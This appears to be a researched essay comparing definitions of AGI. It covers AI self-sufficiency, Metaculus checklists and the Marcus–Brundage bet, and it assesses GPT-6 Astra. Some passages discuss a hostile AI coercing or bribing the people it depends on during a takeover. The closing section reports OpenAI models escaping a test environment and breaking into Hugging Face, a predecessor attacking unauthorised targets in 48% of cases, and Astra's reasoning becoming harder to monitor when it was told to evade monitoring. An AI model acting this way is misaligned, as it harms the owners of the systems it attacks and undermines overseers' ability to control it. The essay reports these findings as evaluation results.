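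However, Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots. Forethought tentatively estimates that the number of robots could double about once a year if there were plenty of AI to direct them. Specialised machines might also do much of the work, so fewer humanoids would be needed. Cotra's short delay is possible if automation is well under way before AI can do the last few tasks, but much less likely if factories have to start from today's numbers.

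People could also choose to slow the process down. Yamakawa suggests that humanity might keep AI dependent on human labour as bargaining power, but warns that this could entrench conflict if the AIs wanted to survive.

### Lee's fifty years

Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives the most detailed published reply. He puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

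Lee mainly argues that physical technology spreads slowly even when it works. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches around a university. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, repair costs and thin profit margins slowed their spread. He would expect it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to hundreds of millions of affordable ones.

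How long robots last could matter as much as how many are built. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. Denain and Rivière calculate that the current supply of precision gears would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. That output would sustain 5 million robots if each lasted ten years, but fewer than 10,000 if each lasted a week and nobody could repair it.

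Cotra thinks the main problem with today's humanoids is their "brains", which are improving quickly. Lee also doubts their bodies, especially the hands, which have far less sense of touch than human hands. Figure's rise from 9% to 56% supports Cotra to some extent, because it came from better training data. But folding a towel requires much less precision than repairing a lithography machine, so the result doesn't show that the hands are good enough.

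Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who know how to adjust one particular machine. Cotra answers that companies have a financial reason to train AI on this knowledge while the experts are still there, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest from textbooks and by trial and error. Her first argument is stronger for chip factories than for obscure suppliers, where automation would earn less. Her second depends on whether the AIs could learn to make new chips before the ones they were running on wore out.

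Cotra thinks AI could also survive without humans by means other than robots. AI far more intelligent than people might direct laboratory research that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that this is possible but thinks it could take decades. If Cotra is right, people watching the robot industry could get little warning before AI becomes self-sufficient.

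### Control before independence

Although Lee forecasts that AI self-sufficiency is a long way off, he thinks AI could in theory run a whole society a decade or more before robots could replace people, by giving instructions to workers who wore cameras and earpieces. He hopes people would refuse. Forethought also expects a period in which AI directs human workers before factories become fully autonomous, because directing workers requires progress only in AI's mental abilities.

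An AI could therefore be capable of taking over and still fail Cotra's test for many years. It could use the people under its control to build the robots and factories it lacked. Cotra accepts this and says nobody should wait for self-sufficient AI before taking precautions. She still finds it useful to ask how a hostile AI would eventually manage without people, because its steps toward self-sufficiency might expose it.

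The criterion is also very hard to apply near the threshold. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research, robots are common, and people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain. Nobody would know whether those people were essential. Locking the staff out of one chip factory for a month wouldn't settle the question, because the factory would still receive electricity, chemicals and spare parts from places where people worked.

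In her later post, Cotra divides the transition into three milestones, which she applies separately to AI research and to AI production. "Adequacy" is the first point at which machines could produce anything at all without people. At "parity", removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would increase output.

| Stage | Chips made without people | Chips made without AI |
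|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60,000 |
| Adequacy | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Parity | 45,000 | 40,000 |
| Supremacy | 105,000 | 10,000 |

Adequacy in production is not enough for self-sufficiency. If 10,000 chips wear out each year, an AI population that makes 5,000 will shrink. In the example, the population becomes able to sustain itself somewhere between adequacy and parity. At that point no company would have reason to send its workers home, because it would lose most of its output, so the threshold could pass without anyone noticing.

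Cotra would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how many people AI still needs. That number would be useful to know long before it reached zero, because an AI that depended on 10 million people would need the cooperation of a large part of society, while one that depended on a thousand might be able to bribe or coerce enough of them. Lee doubts that the number could fall to thousands while any human work remained, because the last few tasks are scattered around the world. For example, a mine in Chile that still needs a person for 1% of the work needs that person to be in Chile.

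## Checklists that settle forecasting questions and bets

Cotra's threshold could pass without anyone noticing, which makes it a poor subject for a bet. Forecasting websites have to score their users, and people who lose bets have to pay, so forecasting questions and bets both need resolution criteria, which are written rules for settling a question. A stranger should be able to apply them. If the rules are unclear, two people who both answer "2030" may be predicting different events, and whoever settles the question can choose a meaning after seeing what happened.

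A question about AGI has to be settled by something outsiders can check, such as a public exam result, so question writers replace "broad, human-level ability" with a few demonstrations that seem to require it. Forecasters then predict the demonstrations, which may come before or after anything they would call AGI. People can also exploit the precise wording. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are always "gaming resolution criteria".

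### Two lists on Metaculus

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, and people often quote either one as the site's AGI forecast. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in January 2020, and Our World in Data (2023) reproduces part of its rules. The second question drops the word "weakly" and has a harder checklist, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies for a play-money market.

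| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a set of academic questions by Hendrycks and others |
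| Mathematics or code | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the coding test APPS, with one answer per problem |
| Games or robotics | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play, using only the screen and standard controls | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions a person could read |
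| Human standard | A typical graduate could easily do everything | At least some people could do everything |

The Loebner Prize was a contest for chatbots. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* explains that a program wins silver only if it convinces the judges that the human is the machine. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs knowledge of the world to interpret, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". In an adversarial Turing test, the judges ask difficult questions chosen to expose the machine.

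Both lists require a single system, rather than a bundle of specialised programs, to complete every task. The system should be able to explain its answer to an exam question or describe its progress while it plays the game or builds the car.

The general question can resolve in three ways: a public demonstration of all four abilities, a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system has them, or a majority vote by the question's author and two experts the author chooses. The list greatly narrows the room for disagreement, but the rules still leave some matters to judgement. Metaculus staff decide whether a Turing test was well designed, for example, and somebody has to decide what counts as "satisfactorily" assembling a car.

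### What still holds the questions open

By one count, AI has met every criterion on the weak list except the Atari game. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 the Turing test. These are three different models, but a single newer model could probably pass all three tests.

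A strict reader would also consider the Turing test item unresolved. Chen and colleagues cite a test from March 2025 in which people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. But those conversations lasted only five minutes, and Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the Loebner item as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest item on the list because it is the only one where people are trying to make the machine fail.

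AI can easily reach the score that the SAT item requires, but the item also limits how many SAT exams can be in the model's training data. A model that has read much of the internet has probably seen more than ten. AI companies rarely publish their training data, so nobody outside the company could check whether a model had stayed within the limit.

The question about *Montezuma's Revenge* may be open mainly because nobody has run the right test. The game dates from 1984, and AI companies have little to gain from playing it under these conditions today. Models can already play much more complicated games. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes an enthusiast's experiment in which the model played through a whole 3D puzzle game, at a list price of $571.18. The Atari game needs well-timed jumps, so a model that thinks for several seconds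 about each move would have to pause it, and someone would have to decide whether the rules allow that.

The model car is a more serious obstacle on the general list. Humanoid robots that still struggle with household chores are unlikely to fit small parts together reliably. But one success would be enough, and the developers could choose the robot's hands. They would still have to use the same system for the car, the conversation and the exams.

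The other items on the general list depend partly on what companies choose to test. Longterm Wiki summarises an older analysis that put AI closest to meeting the language and reasoning items and further behind in robotics and coding. AI has become much better at coding since then, but few companies have a reason to report scores on APPS when harder tests exist. By 2025, leading models had averaged more than 90% on the academic questions. Scoring 75% in every subject, as the list requires, is harder and depends on the answer key as well as the AI. If the key were wrong for 30% of a subject's questions, a system that answered every question correctly would score 70% and fail.

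### Too late and too early

A checklist that requires every item is complete only when the last one is done. If each of four items had an independent 80% chance of being done by 2028, the whole list would have only a 41% chance. An obsolete item can therefore delay a "yes" for years, even if AI could do it tomorrow. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet "no" because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the rule about a single system.

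The same list can produce a "yes" too early, because every item on both lists is fairly short. An AI could pass a two-hour conversation and several exams but be unable to run a project for a month, so it couldn't replace most office workers. But an AI that could do every office job and couldn't control a robot would fail the general list.

The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that its author wouldn't feel comfortable using the term "AGI" for the first system to pass the general list. Only a handful of people traded in it, so the figure is weak evidence. But the author's worry is reasonable, because a system that could never develop a new ability for itself might pass all four items.

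A checklist can require only some of its items, so that a single failure doesn't decide the outcome. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* covers a bet in which the people expecting slower progress would lose if any two events on a list happened by the end of 2025. The events included a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a robot that could wash dishes and put them away without breaking any, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. Two were enough because the list was designed to detect fast progress. They would be much weaker evidence of generality than passing all four items on a Metaculus list.

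### How the medians have moved

In July 2023 the median forecast for weakly general AI was January 2026, which The Decoder described as about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020. The median has since moved several times.

| When people made the forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | About 31 years |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5 years |
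| December 2024 | December 2026 | 2 years |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 2 years |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 2 years |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 months |

From December 2024 to June 2026, the median forecast stayed two years away even though AI improved a great deal. This may be partly because forecasters were waiting for someone to run the tests. Many experts also pushed their AGI dates back during 2025 and then brought them forward again as evidence of faster progress accumulated, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*.

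The median forecast for the arrival of general AI was June 2033 in October 2025 and February 2033 in Metaculus figures from June 2026. By October 2026 it had moved more than two years earlier, to 8 November 2030. Forecasters remain very uncertain. The middle half of the Metaculus distribution runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

More than 1,800 people have forecast each question, but nobody knows how many of them read the detailed resolution criteria. Some may be predicting when they personally expect AGI. If so, the median mixes forecasts of specific tasks, such as assembling a model car, with forecasts of something much broader, and neither kind of forecast alone explains changes in the median.

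### The adversarial Turing test as a definition

Some forecasters use the adversarial Turing test on its own. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, used it to define AGI in forecasts published in January 2023. The test is attractive because the judges can ask about anything, so developers can't prepare for a fixed list of questions.

"Passing" still needs a definition. A later Metaculus question requires a conversation of at least two hours, judges who are experts in how AI systems fail, and human participants who are also experts and who try to prove that they are human. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of these participants. With ten judges and five human participants, the AI would pass if five judges each rated it as more human than at least one participant, so it doesn't have to seem more human than the average participant.

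The main objection to this test is that a machine could remain easy to tell from a human long after it became extremely powerful. Today's chatbots refuse to explain how to make chemical weapons, so a judge could expose one by asking. A company could train a model to behave more like a person, but it might have no commercial reason to. AI could therefore transform the economy, or take over the world, while still failing the test because it was too fast, too knowledgeable or too polite to pass as human.

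An AI with little effect on the world can also pass the test. It might cost more than a human worker, face regulatory restrictions, or lack goals that would lead it to seek power. Imitating a person for two hours is good evidence of broad conversational ability, but it is little evidence of how much an AI costs, whether it can complete long projects, or how dangerous it is.

One critic of Samotsvety's choice preferred to forecast economic growth and the danger itself, and also suggested asking when world energy use would first exceed 130% of its level in every previous year. Energy use could show a takeover that GDP did not, because AI systems that seized the world's resources might use enormous amounts of power while the human economy collapsed. But it would not show a takeover by an AI that had yet to build much industry.

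### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and sceptic of generative AI, has tried to define AGI through bets for several years. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk to bet that AI would do three of five tasks. In December 2024, Marcus agreed on a longer list with Miles Brundage, who had recently left his role advising OpenAI on AGI readiness. Their list, published in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, requires AI to be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

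| | Task | Human level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new film, including its humour and plot twists, and summarise it accurately | Ordinary adult |
| 2 | Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Ordinary adult |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
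| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert |
| 6 | Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert | Expert |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-level books, both fiction and non-fiction, almost unaided | The most proficient people |
| 8 | Write Oscar-level screenplays almost unaided | The most proficient people |
| 9 | Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries almost unaided | The most proficient people |
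| 10 | Translate mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | The most proficient people |

The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on robot hardware. They later narrowed the tenth task to proofs that rely on mathematics already in formal libraries, or close to it. AI would have to translate all 20 papers from a set covering different fields.

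A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the bet. The judges can count a task that nobody has attempted if AI could do it at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. This avoids the problem with the Atari game, since a task can't delay the bet just because it has no commercial value. It also gives the judges much more discretion, because they may have to decide what AI could have done. The judges may allow some tailoring to each task, but not ten completely separate systems.

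If AI can do eight tasks, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those stakes, Brundage would need a 91% chance of winning to break even (20,000 ÷ 22,000). But each man has promised to donate his share whatever happens, so the bet mostly decides who chooses the charity, and the odds are only a rough guide to Brundage's confidence. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

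The judges' verdict is more than a year away, so any count is unofficial. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged that AI could perhaps do the reading task by the end of 2025, but certainly not four of the ten. Several other tasks look much closer now. On task 4, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on unfamiliar games, where the best models had scored 0.5% or less in March. Yet slightly older models didn't improve when Epoch AI had them play the card game *Earthborne Rangers* up to 30 times, even with encouragement to take notes and learn from their mistakes.

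On task 6, Cotra describes agents that have written a browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. They did so "not perfectly", and the standard is bug-free code. On task 10, OpenAI has used GPT-6 Astra to formalise its Navier–Stokes proof. This is a strong sign that AI can do the work, but the bet requires success on 20 papers.

Even if the judges accepted all six ordinary and expert tasks, AI would still need two of the four hardest. If one of those was the translation of proofs, the eighth task would have to be a book, a screenplay or a scientific discovery. The Navier–Stokes proof could also matter, because the judges would have to decide whether a great result in mathematics counts as a "Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery and how much people contributed to the proof.

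Marcus and Brundage agree that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI was general, which isn't quite the same as calling it AGI. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus argues that good benchmark scores are not enough, even across many tasks. The bet partly meets his objection because people will judge open-ended work such as books and legal briefs.

A more serious complaint is that the tasks are too hard. Marcus pointed to them again in September 2026 when he disputed Nvidia's announcement of AGI, but Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of them look more like superintelligence. Hardly anyone can write a Pulitzer-level book, let alone make a Nobel-level discovery as well. Brundage would lose the bet if an AI matched ordinary adults and professionals on only the first six tasks, although that AI would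 come close to some of the definitions of AGI based on average human ability.

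## GPT-6 Astra held against the definitions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September 2026. By Sunday, two of the best-known people in the industry had said that AGI was here, and critics were asking what they meant by it. Astra is a good test case for the definitions because OpenAI and outside testers have published many results for it.

### The announcements and the replies

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch that people might one day look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Android Authority notes that OpenAI has not officially called the model AGI.

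Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but AGI had turned out to be "this blurry thing". His prediction is about public opinion, so a poll could test it better than a benchmark could.

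On 6 September Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more of Nvidia's AI processors. TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that on the same day OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. The consultancy Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang does, which is a reason to want evidence from someone else, though it doesn't make him wrong. Marcus also has a stake in the question, through his bet with Miles Brundage.

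In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the definitions themselves. She asks why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence, and which humans a system must be "smarter" than. She doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because in her view no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That is a better reason to say nobody can tell whether Astra is AGI than to say it isn't. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales makes a claim that people can check. He is sure there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't.

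OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". The company's contract with Microsoft also no longer depended on AGI.

### Earlier models that people called AGI

People had announced the arrival of AGI at least three times before Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig said in 2023 that it already existed, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that a model that masters language can take on an open-ended range of tasks. He accepts that people are different, since someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak and still play chess.

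The economist Tyler Cowen called OpenAI's o3 AGI when it came out in April 2025, because it answered questions on a vast range of topics better than people do. Around the end of that year Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI when it ran inside the company's coding tool. Ball's standard was more demanding than Cowen's because he was judging work done by an agent rather than answers to questions.

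Huang had also declared AGI in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast, where the test under discussion was whether AI could create a company worth $1 billion (Fortune, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, 2026). He didn't mention this test in September. Roytburg asked the technology analyst Gil Luria whether Astra could pass it, and Luria said that it could in theory, but that until someone sees an AI build such a business, "it's a hypothetical" (*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026).

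Anyone who thinks AGI arrived with Astra in particular has to explain what Astra can do that its rivals can't, because several of them beat it on broad measures. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a score of 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Three Anthropic models already on the market scored between 62.1 and 65.7. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

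### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs the research field's main conference and journal, published its assessment of Brockman and Huang's statements. Since neither had named a definition, the society collected the tests researchers have proposed over the decades and looked for public results from Astra on each. It did not run any tests of its own.

The list starts with Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game and includes Nilsson's employment test, METR's time horizons, DeepMind's levels and the ten tasks in the bet between Marcus and Brundage. It also has older proposals from robotics, such as Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee.

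The society found evidence for several proposed components of general intelligence, but said nobody had directly tested Astra on others. For two of the oldest proposals, the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. A machine passes the Lovelace Test by producing something its designers can't explain from the way they built it. An older model's results are reasonable evidence about a successor, but weak support for the claim that something new arrived in September.

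OpenAI's launch results cover computer use, office work, programming, mathematics, science, health and cybersecurity. None involves a robot, so they can't show whether Astra would pass the coffee test. They also don't show whether it could hold down a job for several weeks.

### What Astra's scores measure

Five results come up most often in arguments about Astra.

| Test | What the AI does | Astra | Best rival or earlier model in OpenAI's comparison |
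|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learns unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9% | 30.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves very difficult mathematics problems | 97.6% | 90.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operates ordinary computer software | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Carries out tasks on a computer as an agent | 59.3% | 55.5% |
| AutomationBench | Automates professional work | 41.4% | 31.4% |

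The percentages are not on the same scale. OSWorld 2.0 gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, so Astra's 72.6% is not the share of tasks it completed. OpenAI also used a subset of the tasks that works without internet access. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%.

OpenAI ran each test at several settings for how long the model reasons and published the best score. That score is a fair measure of what the model can do, but a user who picks one setting for everything will get somewhat worse results.

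Astra's scores are still uneven. It scored close to the maximum on FrontierMath but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, though that is more than double Sol's 18.1%. Most people couldn't solve a single problem on FrontierMath's hardest tier, while many office workers automate routine work for a living. But OpenAI gives no human score for AutomationBench, so Astra's score alone is not enough to tell whether it is worse at the benchmark than those workers.

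### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. Under the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

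Keeping that reasoning greatly improves the score when the model reasons only briefly. At the "low" setting, ARC Prize measured 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter. At the highest setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. The adapter's best score was 99.9%, at the setting called "high". That run cost about $19,000, while the 62.7% run cost about $26,000. The adapter was presumably cheaper because the model didn't have to work out the same things repeatedly.

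Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits making this mistake in its own coverage. The fair comparison uses Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still eight times Sol's score.

The right score for Astra depends on what counts as the system. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter is closer to what OpenAI's customers can use. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind, who would test a system with all its built-in tools, would presumably prefer the 99.9% score.

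Astra's 99.9% is also less unusual than it looks. The software project Strands Agents reports that Anthropic's Opus 5, which was available before Astra, scored 99.95% with the project's own harness, against 30.16% in the official results. Strands Agents is advertising its product and has an incentive to publish its best run. But if a nearly perfect score on these games were enough for AGI, adding the right software to Opus 5 would have made it AGI too.

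With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it wasn't winning by brute force. It kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were and which moves came next. Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he was delighted by this but added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

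ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but declines to call it AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games in ARC Prize's test have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, which much of life lacks. When the foundation launched the test, it said a full score would not prove AGI, because a set of games can only sample the skills that the foundation's definition of AGI covers.

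### Astra's verdicts, criterion by criterion

"Untested" in this table means that nobody has published the result that the criterion requires.

| Criterion | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Broad ability like an individual person's (Chen and colleagues) | Met | Weaker models had already met it |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Not met | No physical work, and modest scores on some office work |
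| Being hired for jobs worth half of all pay (Mann) | Untested | No published trials lasting months |
| World growth of 10% or more | Not met | Growth nowhere near the threshold |
| 100% on ten mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Untested | No official score; long-term memory a likely obstacle |
| Above the human median on ten faculties (DeepMind) | Untested | No published profile |
| Automated AI researcher | Not met | People still direct the research |
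| Ability to take over | Untested | Exceptional hacking skills, but no test of the whole |
| Having caused a global catastrophe | Not met | No such catastrophe |
| Self-sufficient AI (Cotra) | Not met | Dependence on human workers throughout the supply chain |
| Metaculus's list for general AI | Not met | No demonstration of the model car |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Not met so far | No ruling from the judges; deadline at the end of 2027 |

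**Work.** A system without a body can't do physical work, so it has to outperform people at nearly all other work to outperform them at most work. Astra doesn't look close to that. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, 50.0% on OpenAI's internal design tasks, and 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks. The verdict is less certain if only computer work counts, because those scores don't come with a human comparison. OpenAI's launch tables also leave out the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, OpenAI's own test of AI against professionals.

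Mann's trials would be more informative, but they take one to three months per job. Even an employer who hired Astra in its first week would not have finished a three-month trial until December.

**Growth.** World growth would have to more than triple to reach Nadella's 10%. Investors don't expect that soon. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that the best place to look for such expectations is the real interest rate, the return on government bonds after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth should add about one point to real rates, so a rise in growth from 3% to 10% should add about seven.

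Real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, but Halperin attributes some of this to heavy spending on data centres. Astra's release added very little to the rise. Halperin also cites Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi of MIT, who found that long-term bond yields tend to drop when companies release major models, by an average of just over 0.1 percentage points. He thinks this would suggest that the models disappointed investors.

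Share prices are harder to interpret. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia fell by 2% while CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose by 15%. Halperin points out that real AGI could make Nvidia's shares fall, because higher interest rates reduce the present value of future profits. Interest rates are evidence of what investors expect from AI, and investors may be wrong, so whether a growth-based definition has been met depends on actual growth.

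**Cognitive ability.** Chen and colleagues published their case months before Astra existed, and it applies to Astra even more strongly. It is much harder to tell whether Astra passes the ten-ability test, because nobody has published an official score for any model since GPT-5.

Long-term memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero, has improved in practice. In OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, Astra can keep notes during sessions too long for it to process at once, and can search earlier parts of a session for details missing from its notes. It also scored 96.3% on a test of finding details in texts of up to about a million tokens (word fragments). Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call these abilities workarounds. Looking up what happened is different from getting better at a job over several months.

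Forrester also complains that what Astra learns "dies with the run", but still calls it AGI. In August 2025 the consultancy defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. It set out four stages, and now says that Astra meets the first, "competent" AGI. Forrester deserves credit for writing down its criteria a year in advance. But its definition of competent AGI describes software that works within a specific domain under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with the word "general" or with most people's idea of autonomy.

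**AI research.** Astra can contribute to original research. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced that bound to 240. OpenAI announced that Astra had helped reduce it to 186. The model also improved part of a result on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. Ben Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it lacks a creative spark and does only what he could do himself, but faster. The results on primes suggest that this isn't true in every field.

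For AI research, as distinct from mathematics, the closest evidence is that other models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training, which Axios reports as a first for OpenAI. OpenAI also says it has built an "automated research intern". But people at the company still choose the questions and judge the results, so Astra is not an automated researcher.

**Self-sufficiency.** Astra took more than 100,000 Nvidia processors to train, and Huang has promised 400,000 more. OpenAI has used its models to help design a chip of its own. Brockman says that near the deadline, engineers let a model keep optimising the design for a month without studying all its changes, because software could verify that the design was still correct. This automation is impressive, but it covers only one step. OpenAI still needs Nvidia's chips, and people still build the factories, mines and power stations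 needed to produce and run them. Buterin's version of the criterion, which gives the AI robot bodies, is a thought experiment that can't be tested.

**Checklists.** Both Metaculus questions were still open in October. Marcus wrote on launch day that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks. His assessment may be too harsh, given Astra's results on unfamiliar games, but even generous judges would have trouble finding eight successes today.

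Press coverage has made the bet look like a test of ordinary ability. Roytburg uses the list to make the standard of a "well-educated adult" concrete, and gives an Oscar-calibre screenplay as an example of what such a person can write. That standard comes from the ten-ability definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, whereas Marcus and Brundage took some of their tasks from proposals for AI that could match leading humans. Marcus also helped develop the ten-ability definition, so he could have used its more ordinary standard when he replied to Huang.

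### Hacking, and the models that followed

The evidence on takeover is mostly about hacking. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Experts found that Astra could break into hardened web browsers when its safeguards were off. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because old flaws may appear in a model's training data, OpenAI also tested it on flaws from the previous three months. Its score fell to 39.0%, but it also discovered and exploited two unknown flaws during the test.

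On ExploitGym, another test of the same skill, OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time with its safeguards off, compared with 30.3% for Sol, and used substantially fewer tokens. But a working attack on one piece of software is a small part of a takeover. A real company's staff might notice an intrusion and cut the connection, and an AI would also have to overcome banks and armed forces. Nobody has measured Astra's chances against all of these, so the verdict is "untested" rather than "not met".

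Astra's good behaviour in other tests doesn't affect this verdict, because it is evidence of what Astra tends to do, while the criterion concerns what Astra could do if it tried. After OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would attack targets it had no permission to attack. Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. There is also reason for caution about such tests. According to the same launch announcement, when testers explicitly told Astra to evade monitoring, its written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, although it still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require.

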